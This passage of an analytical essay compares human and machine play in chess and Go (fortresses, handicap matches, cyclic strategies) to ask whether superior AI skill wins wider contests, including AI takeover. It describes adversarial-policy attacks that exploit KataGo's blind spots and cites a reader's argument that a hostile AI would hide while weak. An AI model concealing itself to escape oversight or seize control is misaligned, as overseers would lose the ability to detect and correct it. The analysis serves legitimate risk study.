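Speed matters more when players don't take turns. A chess program that finds its move in a millisecond must still wait for its opponent, but in a real-time game it can keep acting. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That ratio greatly overstates the practical advantage, because a program may need billions of switches to make one decision, and organisers can limit how often it acts.

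Richer settings may also contain more weaknesses that nobody has noticed. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game played in an actual room, such as bribing the opponent or moving the pieces while the opponent looks away. *Rich domain* even counts real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than Go confined to the board. It also describes a clock circuit that wired transistors into a radio, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection.

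Most competitions forbid bribery and sabotage, so these examples are weak evidence of who would win within the rules. They are more relevant to hacking, where finding an unnoticed flaw is often the whole task. More hidden weaknesses help the machine only if it finds more of them than its opponents do, and its own play may contain some too.

### What machines found in chess and Go

If people had been close to perfect play, programs that learnt without human games would mostly have rediscovered what people already knew, and in chess they largely did. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* describes how AlphaZero, after less than a day of self-play, arrived at openings humans had used for hundreds of years. When DeepMind researchers looked inside its neural network, they found calculations that resembled human concepts, such as which side has more valuable pieces,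 along with many they couldn't interpret.

Human players learnt from AlphaZero to push the pawn in front of the king's rook a little more often, and to be less afraid of giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. But AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. One commenter replied that this may only be because chess has no such shortcuts, and that richer domains would have them.

AlphaZero was also well short of perfect play. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, including 5 of the 600 in which it had White and the advantage of moving first. Its mostly familiar style therefore can't show that a perfect player would use the same ideas as humans.

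The best Go programs, by contrast, play openings that experts in 2015 thought were bad, as another commenter on the same essay noted. One is the early "3-3 invasion", in which a player places a stone deep inside a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Human players have since adopted many of these openings. So after centuries of study, experts were still wrong about some common positions near the start of the game.

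A third commenter had proposed this comparison as a test. If self-taught programs found more ideas that humans had missed in Go than in chess, that would suggest that superior intelligence becomes more powerful as games become more open. The result fits that prediction, but it comes from only two games, which differ in more than size. Both games also give players full information and can be simulated exactly, so the comparison is better evidence of how much it is possible to improve on human play than of how much of that improvement machines will achieve in a game like Diplomacy.

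The essay's main reply is that experts can follow most of what the machines do. They can usually explain why AlphaZero's move is a serious candidate, and many of its stranger moves make sense to them after playing out the likely continuations. If people can understand and copy a machine's ideas, part of its lead should disappear as they study its games. But people facing an unfamiliar machine won't have studied its games, and finding a good move with the clock running is much harder than recognising one after seeing it.

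Chess players have had many years to learn from engines stronger than themselves. The essay looks at average centipawn loss in world championship games, which measures how much each move worsens a player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, as evaluated by an engine. The figures show no sudden improvement in the 2000s or 2010s, although progress may have sped up slightly. Centipawn loss can't fall below zero, so the best players have little room to show large gains. Still, the figures suggest that access to the engines' ideas was not enough to let people play like engines. AlphaZero beats grandmasters mainly by doing familiar things, such as controlling the centre and protecting its king, more accurately and consistently than they can.

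## The view that superior depth is enough

If a machine can beat grandmasters mainly by doing familiar things better, it may not need a wider range of play than theirs. The fortress positions in *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* suggest it may not even need to match a beginner in every position.

### Why a beginner sees the draw and an engine doesn't

In the essay's position, White has extra pieces, including rooks, but a wall of pawns keeps them out. A beginner can work out the result in a few steps. The pawns block each other, so none of them can advance, and White's pieces have no way around. White can offer Black a rook, hoping that the capture will open the wall, but Black doesn't have to take it. Black's king always has a safe square to move to, so Black is never forced to disturb the wall. This stays true however many moves are played, so the game is a draw. Either side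 can claim the draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move.

Stockfish evaluates the position differently. It searches through its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function, nowadays a small neural network, then scores the position at the end of each line. The program carries these scores back to the current position by assuming that each side chooses its best moves. Extra rooks nearly always win, so they earn a high score. In a fortress, White is still two rooks ahead at the end of every line but still not winning, and the score stays high until the search reaches the fifty-move limit.

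Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, followed these scores through one position. White can capture the black queen with a knight, and every leading program of the time did so. Black recaptures and then closes the last gap in the pawn wall, which leaves White with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. The program Rybka scored White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80, in units of roughly one pawn, whether it looked 2 half-moves ahead or 20. In a winning position, the score tends to rise with depth because the program finds ways to win more material or give checkmate. Guid and Bratko found flat scores in all twelve fortresses they tested with two programs, and they proposed using the flatness as a warning sign of a fortress.

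The mistake lost White half a point, since White could have won by ignoring the queen and using a slower plan. Misjudging a fortress can also lose more than that, or nothing. The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* describes a position in which most computers would take a rook, open their own wall and lose. A chess column in Business Standard discusses a locked position by the physicist Roger Penrose that engines evaluate as lost for White, though they still find the right moves and draw when defending it.

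### From fortresses to AI in general

The essay's author recalls only one occasion on which human analysis beat the engine's, when he or she and a friend spent hours on a puzzle and found a fortress ten moves deep. A commenter says Stockfish's developers have done little about the problem because they accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the added complexity. The commenter thinks a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall would be fairly easy to make.

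The author concludes from this that an AI would not have to beat people at every task to win a struggle with them for control of the future. The author expects that an AI that outdid humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, would be quite capable of taking over the world.

The example of chess is enough to refute the claim that a machine must be better than people at everything before it can dominate them, but it doesn't show that a machine with gaps in its ability will dominate in another contest. That depends on how often the gaps matter in that contest. Chess favours the essay's argument because a player who knows about Stockfish's gap can rarely exploit it.

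### Opponents who choose the ground

A creative opponent can influence which situations the machine faces. A hacker picks which system to attack, a general can refuse battle on open ground, and a politician who is losing an argument can change the subject. If opponents can steer the contest this way, the machine's average strength matters less than its strength in the worst situation they can reach. On this view, Stockfish's gap rarely matters because the rules of chess make it hard to exploit. Every game starts from the same position, and building a wall of locked pawns depends partly on where the other side's pawns are. A human also has to survive against Stockfish long enough to build the wall, and usually gets only a draw.

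The test games between versions of Stockfish are also a poor way to find this kind of weakness, for the same reason that self-play is. They measure how much fortresses hurt Stockfish's results against a similar program, but not how much they would hurt its results against an opponent who was looking for them.

People steered chess programs into their blind spots when the programs were no stronger than their human opponents, or only slightly stronger. In 2002, the grandmaster Ilya Smirin, in trouble against the program HIARCS, built a fortress out of his pawns and drew. That same year the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, tied an eight-game match with Deep Fritz, winning two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages beyond the program's search. Four years later Kramnik lost a match to a newer version running on an ordinary desktop computer, and there has been no major match between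 a human and a computer since. The programs still had trouble with fortresses, but they had become so much better at everything else that people could no longer exploit this weakness.

The essay says that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, does no better than Stockfish on fortresses, but Leela did better in at least one game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress and drew. Stockfish gave itself a score of +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, although a score that high normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. The paper's largest network, without any search, rated the position a probable draw and gave 93% probability to the only move that held it.

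Leela has since become even stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points, and that versions of Leela with such networks won three tournaments that Stockfish also entered. Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest engine. Nobody has measured how much of Leela's gain comes from evaluating fortresses better, and it may be very little.

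A machine's developers can also close a gap once they know about it. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave AlphaZero 53 puzzles made up of fortresses and positions like Penrose's. It solved about 4% of them, although humans can solve most puzzles of this kind. After it practised by playing games from the puzzle positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96%. The Stockfish essay proposes that engines may have a deeper flaw, which is that they evaluate a position piece by piece while humans see it as a whole. AlphaZero's improvement suggests that much of the trouble was lack of practice, since its ordinary games against itself almost never produced such positions.

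Training helped AlphaZero more when the new puzzles were similar to the ones it had trained on. After training on a random part of the set, it solved 88% of the rest. When it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on another, its success rate was only 12%. Developers may therefore need to find each kind of weakness separately, and in a contest that happens only once, an opponent who finds one first can exploit it before it is fixed.

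### Rival styles and the spinning top

Whether a weaker player can win by choosing the right style of play depends on cyclic strength, the pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In many war games, an early attack beats a player who is investing in growth, a solid defence beats the early attack, and growth beats the solid defence. None of the three is best, and a player who knows which one the opponent will choose has a large advantage. At the opposite extreme, the more skilful player always wins, whatever styles the players choose.

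*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy lie between these extremes and share a characteristic shape. Height represents how strong a way of playing is, and the width at each height represents how many rival styles beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few ways of playing lose to everything, and very wide in the middle. It narrows again towards the top, because the best players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and results depend mostly on skill. If this is right, a machine near the top is unlikely to lose to a player just because their style is unusual.

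Part of the claim about the wide middle can be proved. Suppose players use their early moves as a code to announce an identity number. Each reads the other's number, looks up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. Any pattern of wins and losses can then occur, including a single cycle containing every player, provided there is time to send the numbers before the game is decided. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such players. In Go, each side can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones in its own half of the board, so there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft, the figure is 2^36000.

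More open games therefore contain vastly longer cycles. But nobody would seriously play these coded strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues point out that they are weak. The proof doesn't show that the top is narrow, which is what matters for a very strong machine.

Their evidence came from experiments with nine games. In eight of them, including Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, they created about 1,000 players per game by varying how far a search program looked ahead and the random choices it made beyond that point. Some of the players tried to lose. The researchers worked out the equilibrium mixture of all the players, set aside those it used as a group, and repeated this with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, the first group would contain all three choices, while in a game of pure skill every group would contain a single player. The size of a group shows how many styles compete at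 that level. In all nine games, the groups were largest at medium strength and smaller at the top.

The evidence is weaker for the ninth game, StarCraft. Its 900 players came from the training league of DeepMind's program AlphaStar, in which new players learnt to beat the existing ones, so the shape may reflect the training as much as the game. Full-sized chess wasn't among the nine, but Zahavy and colleagues found some indirect evidence that its top is narrow. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play in different styles. Choosing the best player for each opening made the team only about 50 Elo points stronger than the original AlphaZero, whereas taking away AlphaZero's search makes it about 1,000 points weaker. More elaborate ways of matching players with opponents during training didn't help much either, and they think this may be because chess has little cyclic strength.

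Two games that Czarnecki and colleagues tested separately don't have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, each player secretly divides a number of units among several fields and wins the fields where they have more. The groups of strategies keep growing towards the top, because any predictable division has a counter and good players have to mix more and more divisions. Kuhn poker, a miniature game with three cards, looks similar. Blotto players can't see each other's choices and poker players can't see each other's cards, so the narrow top may not extend to games with hidden choices or hidden information. A machine can still protect itself in both games with an equilibrium strategy, but it needs to be unpredictable as well as strong.

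Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each group, taken as a whole, does at least as well as the groups below it, but not that every member does. This gap in the theory matters for any real machine, because a particular strong player can have a weakness that a much weaker player exploits. Researchers have found such weaknesses in Go programs that beat every professional.

### Skill lead against counter-style

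A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a lead in skill trades off against a good choice of style. Let d be the machine's lead in skill and c the amount that the opponent gains by picking the style that works best against it. The machine's chance of winning is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − c))

Superior depth is enough when d is clearly larger than c. With d = 4 and c = 1, the machine wins 1/(1 + e^−3), or 95%, of its games. It would win 98% against an ordinary style, so the counter-style makes little difference. With d = 1 and c = 2, the machine wins only 27%, although it is the more skilful player and would win 73% against an ordinary style.

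This is the Elo formula with an extra term, and one unit of d is worth about 174 Elo points. Stockfish's lead of 818 points over Carlsen's record rating means d = 4.7, so a human would need a style worth 818 points to draw level. Anyone can download Stockfish and practise against it without limit, but no one has found such a style. Kramnik's 2002 match fits the other case, in which d was close to zero and even a modest c could win games.

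A more open game offers more styles to choose from, but c may grow much more slowly than their number. Suppose that the effect of each style against the machine varies at random, following a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the opponent somehow knows which style is best. With the machine's lead fixed at d = 4, the results would be:

| Styles to choose from | Average gain from the best one (c) | Machine's chance of winning |
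|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 30% |

Increasing the number of styles from ten to a million only roughly triples c. If d also tripled, to 12, the machine would win more than 99.9% of the time, even against the best of the million styles.

Assuming a bell curve favours the machine, because it makes very large gains extremely rare. But a real program may cope with almost every kind of play and collapse completely against one, which leaves the opponent mainly with the problem of finding it. If each new style has one chance in a thousand of exposing such a weakness, an opponent who can try only ten styles has about a 1% chance of success, while one who can try a thousand has a 63% chance. Opponents who can practise against a copy of the machine are therefore much more dangerous than those who meet it for the first time.

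The model also has only two players. In a game with more players, such as Diplomacy, which Meta's program Cicero played against people, c would have to include whatever an opponent gains by turning the other players against the machine.

The two previous views disagree about how fast d grows with openness, and there is no general theory of how fast c grows. Results against people can help separate d from c. A machine's record against strong players who have never played it mostly reflects d. If its record gets worse once the same players have had months to study it, and their general skill hasn't changed, the drop is an estimate of how much of c they have found.

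## Can greater skill make up for fewer resources? Chess and Go at a handicap

A handicap can reveal differences in strength that are hard to see in even games. Another 50 Elo points would add only about 0.2 points to Stockfish's expected score over a hundred ordinary games against Carlsen. If a handicap reduced its expected score to 50%, the same 50 Elo points would add about 7 points.

A handicap can also measure a difference in skill. If a player who starts without a rook scores 50%, that player's extra skill is worth about one rook against that opponent. Handicap chess has therefore become a test case in the debate about whether people could use greater resources to defeat a more capable AI.

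### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, tested the comparison by playing Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549, with pieces removed from Stockfish's side. Without that handicap, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of less than one point in a million games.

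| Missing from Stockfish's side | Human's lead in material | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | lost every game of a few |
| Rook | 15% | one win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | two wins, two losses |
| Queen | 30% | one loss in ten games, about 90% wins |

The percentages are based on the piece values that beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. With an extra queen, titotal avoided large mistakes and traded pieces whenever possible. The human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, which is 30% more. Once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 points to 18, which is 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was much harder to use because it sits in the corner until late in the game, and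 by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage of that size, since it would still depend on them for electricity and computers. A less capable AI under human control might also defeat a more capable one with fewer resources. titotal added that the experiment can't tell us what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict, and that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

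titotal's results look odd beside handicap games between people. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a player rated 1800 can give a knight to one rated 1400, who can give a knight to one rated 1100. The handicap is worth more between strong players, because weak players soon lose a piece by accident anyway. On this scale, a player rated 1100 with two extra bishops should be a match for a good club player. But titotal scored 50% against a program rated far above any human. Four games prove little, but the ten with an extra queen suggest the same thing, which is that Stockfish plays far below its usual strength when it starts so far behind.

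### Playing for a fallible opponent

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. That works well from an equal position, but when Stockfish is missing its queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so it tends to pick the one that loses least or most slowly. A grandmaster would look for a move that the opponent is likely to answer badly.

Kaufman describes such a choice in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). One move gave up a rook and would have left the opponent an easy win. The other allowed a forced checkmate, but only through a sacrifice that nothing in the position suggested. Both moves lose against perfect play, but Kaufman considers the second better because even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate.

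The comparison takes only a little arithmetic. Let q be the chance that the opponent finds the winning reply and v the machine's expected score if the opponent misses it. The machine's expected score is then

E = (1 − q) × v

Suppose, for illustration, that after losing the rook the machine would draw 2% of the time and lose the rest, for an expected score of 0.01. If it instead allows the checkmate, the opponent has a 70% chance of finding it (q = 0.7), and the machine scores 0.5 when the opponent misses it, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A program that assumes perfect replies sets q to 1 and rates the two moves equally.

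An equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the game, which is a loss from a lost position. A player who gives a large handicap therefore gains nothing from this guarantee and has to take risks to have any chance.

Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero that take such risks. Kaufman, who helps run and tune them, tells their history in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. For the first year, these versions used Leela's ordinary network with "contempt", a setting that makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker than itself by a chosen amount. In early 2024, the team was using a contempt of 450 for games that Leela started without a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Contributors then trained networks for particular missing pieces, and these were much stronger than the ordinary network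 with contempt.

Some of this training carried over to other handicaps. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (July 2025), Kaufman reported that a network trained to play without a rook was about 100 Elo points stronger than the previous network when playing without two knights, two bishops or several other combinations of pieces. It was no better than the existing network at the rook handicap it was trained for.

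Tricks aimed at human weaknesses explain only part of the improvement. Leela's odds programs also avoid trading pieces, the opposite of titotal's strategy. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that avoiding trades is right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is easier to survive than being behind 5 to 4. In the team's tests against programs that imitate human play, the odds versions did far better than any normal engine.

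The outcome of titotal's experiment depended heavily on the choice of program. By late 2025, people needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to score 50% in blitz against the version of Leela that starts without a queen. titotal, more than a thousand rating points weaker, had easily beaten Stockfish at the same handicap. Blitz gives people only a few minutes for the whole game, which explains some of the difference but surely not all of it.

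The comparison is also evidence against the claim that depth is enough, because removing one piece took Stockfish into positions nobody had prepared it for. Specialised training fixed much of the problem once developers knew what to prepare for, as it did with AlphaZero and fortresses.

### Masters and grandmasters with an extra rook

The best test with slow games took place in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how 19 players met at a chess club and played Leela online, with prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer.

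In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 22 out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that score gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, which is 155 points above its opponents' average rating of 2166. With so few games, luck could plausibly have moved the figure by more than 100 points in either direction. Most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the true figure may be higher.

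Against players with master titles, Leela's performance rating rose to 2417. Its settings are designed for an opponent who would score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repeating moves when it is still losing. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on and frequently lost. Because its settings were a poor match for weaker players, Leela drew some games against the people it should have beaten most easily.

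Everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as calculated by the chess website Lichess from Stockfish's evaluations. Some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela usually won by complicating the position until its opponent missed something, either because it was hard to see or because time was short. These were mostly deep tactical mistakes rather than obvious blunders. The people who won simplified the position and reached an endgame where the extra material was enough to win.

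Even the world's best players struggle against the rook-odds program in blitz, despite starting with an extra rook. From February 2025 until the Jerusalem event, the program scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. Nakamura played three matches against the odds programs. He drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, with an extra queen. He lost a blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman reports that Nakamura was surprised at how little difference the larger handicap made. titotal found an earlier match in which a grandmaster scored 80% against the engine Komodo with an extra knight.

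| Leela's handicap | Speed | Human rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | classical | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | classical | about 2400, an international master |
| Two knights | classical | about 2000 |
| Queen | blitz | close to an international master |

These are the Leela team's own estimates, and some rest on very little evidence. In Jerusalem, the knight estimate was based on only two games, both won by Leela, and the two-knight estimate on five. Leela's actual performance rating without two knights was 1743, but the team thinks underrated teenagers lowered it. The rook estimate has much more support.

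A public challenge in early 2026 tested a larger handicap in faster games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Over the first 300 or so games against grandmasters and international masters, Leela scored more than 86%. After the organisers allowed slightly more time, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The international master Felix Xie came next with 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

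Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said that many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped him. That is some evidence that practice against a machine helps people find its weaknesses, although he is also a stronger player than most of the others. Kaufman's forum thread about the Nakamura matches includes another way to resist. A player rated about 2080 on Lichess locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth, drawing five of his fourteen blitz games and losing the other nine. He started each game a rook ahead, so the draws were also good results for Leela.

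The chess results strongly support part of the view that superior depth is enough, because Leela beats most masters from a position they would normally consider hopeless for it, mainly through better calculation. The results also support a weaker form of titotal's conclusion. With a large enough handicap, an elite human beats even a specialised program, but an ordinary player needs a far larger handicap than the games against Stockfish suggested.

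Small material advantages are unusually valuable in chess because even trades make them larger relative to what remains. A side with an extra rook starts with only 15% more material than its opponent, 39 points to 34. If each side then loses 29 points, the side with the extra rook has twice as much left, 10 points to 5. A 15% advantage in money or soldiers may be worth much less in a contest that doesn't allow one-for-one trades.

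### How thinking time narrows the gap

Time is also a resource, and people with a material advantage benefit greatly from having more of it. In the first months of 2024, Leela without a knight had an international (FIDE) performance rating of about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet games, it won 178, drew 2 and lost none, although its opponents averaged 2560 on Lichess. Later versions are stronger, but the same pattern appears when Leela plays without a rook, with a performance rating of 2321 in classical games and 2909 in blitz.

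Those two figures differ by about 600 points. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, people normally play about 500 points better in classical games than in blitz, so odds seem to add only about 100 points to the usual benefit of extra time. Leela moved at blitz speed in both settings, so the comparison mostly measures how much better the humans played with more time.

In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance rating was more than 100 points lower when players received an extra second after each move. Part of the drop may be due to practice, since many of the players had already faced Leela at the faster speed. But even one second per move can matter, because humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and the extra seconds often came when a player was about to lose on time.

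Leela Chess Zero uses these results to define a "fair time control", the speed at which a human and the program are even at a given handicap. Such a speed must exist if the human can beat the program in slow games but loses in fast ones. Part of the machine's lead in blitz therefore comes from its speed, so blitz results will overstate its advantage in contests where people can take days over each decision.

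The effect of time fits the view that AI's lead shrinks in slower contests, but only if "slower" means more time per decision. A contest with more decisions can still favour the machine, because beating Leela in classical chess requires dozens of accurate moves in a row, even when the player has a long time to think about each one.

### Two stones in Go

Handicaps in Go come in smaller steps than in chess. The weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones on the board before White's first move. White receives about 7.5 points for moving second in even games, but usually only half a point in handicap games. With two stones, Black starts with an advantage of about 18.5 points.

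The Go teacher Nate Morse says in Lantz's *go lives* that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones and have one minute per move. Most professionals would presumably need a larger handicap to break even at that speed.

In the most serious match, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone advantage against the open-source program KataGo. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, people in the Go world had thought even one win for Shin would be a success.

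Shin also had a large time advantage, with five hours per game followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), they chose the two advantages together to give both sides roughly equal chances. Headlines about a human victory over AI can easily obscure this, and nobody expects Shin to win a series on even terms.

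If Shin's chance of winning each game were 10%, as it usually is for professionals against FineArt, he would win at least two of three games about 3% of the time. His result is therefore good evidence that he does better at this speed than professionals do in casual games, but three games are too few to establish whether two stones made the match exactly even.

KataGo has a handicap mode that adapts its play to weaker opponents. During part of its training, one copy could search through far more possible moves than the other, and both were given information about the difference. The copy with more search learned to create complications that the weaker one would misjudge. Morse thinks the organisers had at least partly turned off this mode, and that KataGo with it fully on would have made the second game harder for Shin and might have won it. The match may therefore understate what KataGo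 can do when it starts at a disadvantage, just as titotal's games understated what chess programs can do.

Shin knew a lot about his opponent. In the second game, he chose a famous opening sequence, called the flying knife, that fills a large corner and leaves less space for later fighting. Morse describes it as very complicated and says strong players still make mistakes in it, but Shin had memorised the correct moves from studying KataGo itself. In the third game, he avoided fights and accepted small losses in exchange for simpler positions. His lead fell from 18.5 points to 11.5, which still left him comfortably ahead.

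These wins support the argument that people can recover part of a machine's lead by studying it. Chess players with an extra rook won similarly, by simplifying. Simplifying makes a game less open, and the side with more resources did so in both games to give the machine fewer chances to use its skill. This fits the view that openness favours the more skilful player, although the evidence is about positions within a game rather than different games.

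Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because games between the strongest programs are extremely close. If so, and if Shin is roughly KataGo's equal when given two stones, a perfect player would be at most about 33 points better than Shin. The best human would then be only a few stones short of perfect play, even though Go has vastly more positions than chess. But close games are weak evidence of near-perfect play, since programs trained in similar ways may all make the same mistakes.

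KataGo's two-stone lead also looks modest next to its results in even games, where top professionals have almost no chance. A small advantage on each move can win nearly every even game without being large enough to make up for a worse starting position. These handicap results don't establish that machines have a smaller lead in Go than in chess, because the Leela programs trained specifically to play with missing pieces against fallible opponents, and KataGo had much less training of that kind. Nobody has yet measured the two games under matching conditions.

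### Resources that can change hands

In chess and Go, a machine that starts behind has to fight immediately, against an opponent who can see its position and knows the exact handicap. In a war or a political struggle, it might hide, find allies or build up its strength before fighting. One reader replied to titotal that a capable hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, so discovering it early would itself be a contest of intelligence.

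Growth can change the result even without any fighting. Suppose that a machine starts with a fraction f of its opponent's resources and that resources grow continuously, at a rate g for the machine and a lower rate h for the opponent. The machine catches up after

t = ln(1/f) / (g − h)

A side that starts with a tenth of its opponent's resources and grows by 10% a month, against the opponent's 5%, catches up after about 46 months. After ten months it still has only about a sixth of its opponent's resources, so the opponent can still win if it notices the threat and attacks early. Chess has no equivalent of this growth except pawn promotion.

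The fixed board also leaves out some human disadvantages. In chess, one player controls every extra piece, whereas countries in a large alliance may disagree about what to do. But outside chess, people can change the rules, bring in their own AI systems, or cut off supplies the machine needs, so it isn't clear which side these omissions favour overall.

The reader who doubted that people would catch a hostile AI early also pointed to strategy video games. On the hardest settings, the computer opponent often gets far more resources than the player, but good human players still beat it regularly. Their greater skill makes up for a much larger material disadvantage than a missing rook. However, these computer opponents are often weak and predictable, so the example may mainly show how badly they use their resources.

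A better experiment would use a strategy game with growth, hidden information and several players, such as Freeciv. Researchers could train a program to play from a smaller start and exploit human mistakes, limit how fast it acts, and let experts practise against a copy. They could then reduce its starting resources until the experts won half the games. Repeating this with a fully visible map, without growth, and with alliances forbidden would show how each kind of openness affects how far skill can make up for fewer resources. If the program could win half the games with fewer resources when the game was more open, that would support the view that its lead grows with openness, whereas needing more would mean the lead shrinks.

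## Can inventive opponents find a blind spot? Attacks on Go programs

Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to beat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, has beaten a version of KataGo after giving the program nine extra stones. He exploited a weakness that another computer program had found. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes how the team looked for it and how Pelrine, a co-author, learnt to use it.

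### Training a program to beat one opponent

The researchers trained a second Go program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learnt by self-play, which made it better at Go in general. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learnt only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's reply.

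A new program loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started the adversary against an early, much weaker version of KataGo. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has published versions from throughout its training, which made this possible. Once the adversary was winning often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then let KataGo examine more positions before each move.

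The first weakness they found was in how KataGo ended its games. A game of Go finishes when both players pass in turn. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, and KataGo passed as if the rest already belonged to it. The adversary then passed too and won on points, because the rules in use don't count an area as territory while enemy stones remain in it. Two people would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo's training included these rules, and the researchers had switched off its settings for human-style scoring.

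The trick won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It rarely worked once KataGo examined 16 or more positions per move, and a simple rule against passing early stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, which found a far more serious weakness.

### How the attack works on the board

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and takes it off the board. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture, and they often leave it on the board because capturing it would waste moves.

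The attack uses a dead group as bait. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and before the tenth move KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that any good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that formed a closed ring.

From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring from outside. The ring now had enemy stones on both sides and was running out of liberties. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that worked. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for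 most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. Go programmers call each examination a "visit". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 visits per move. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
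|---|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and went back to the last position in each that it could still have won. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

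### Why the program misjudges the ring

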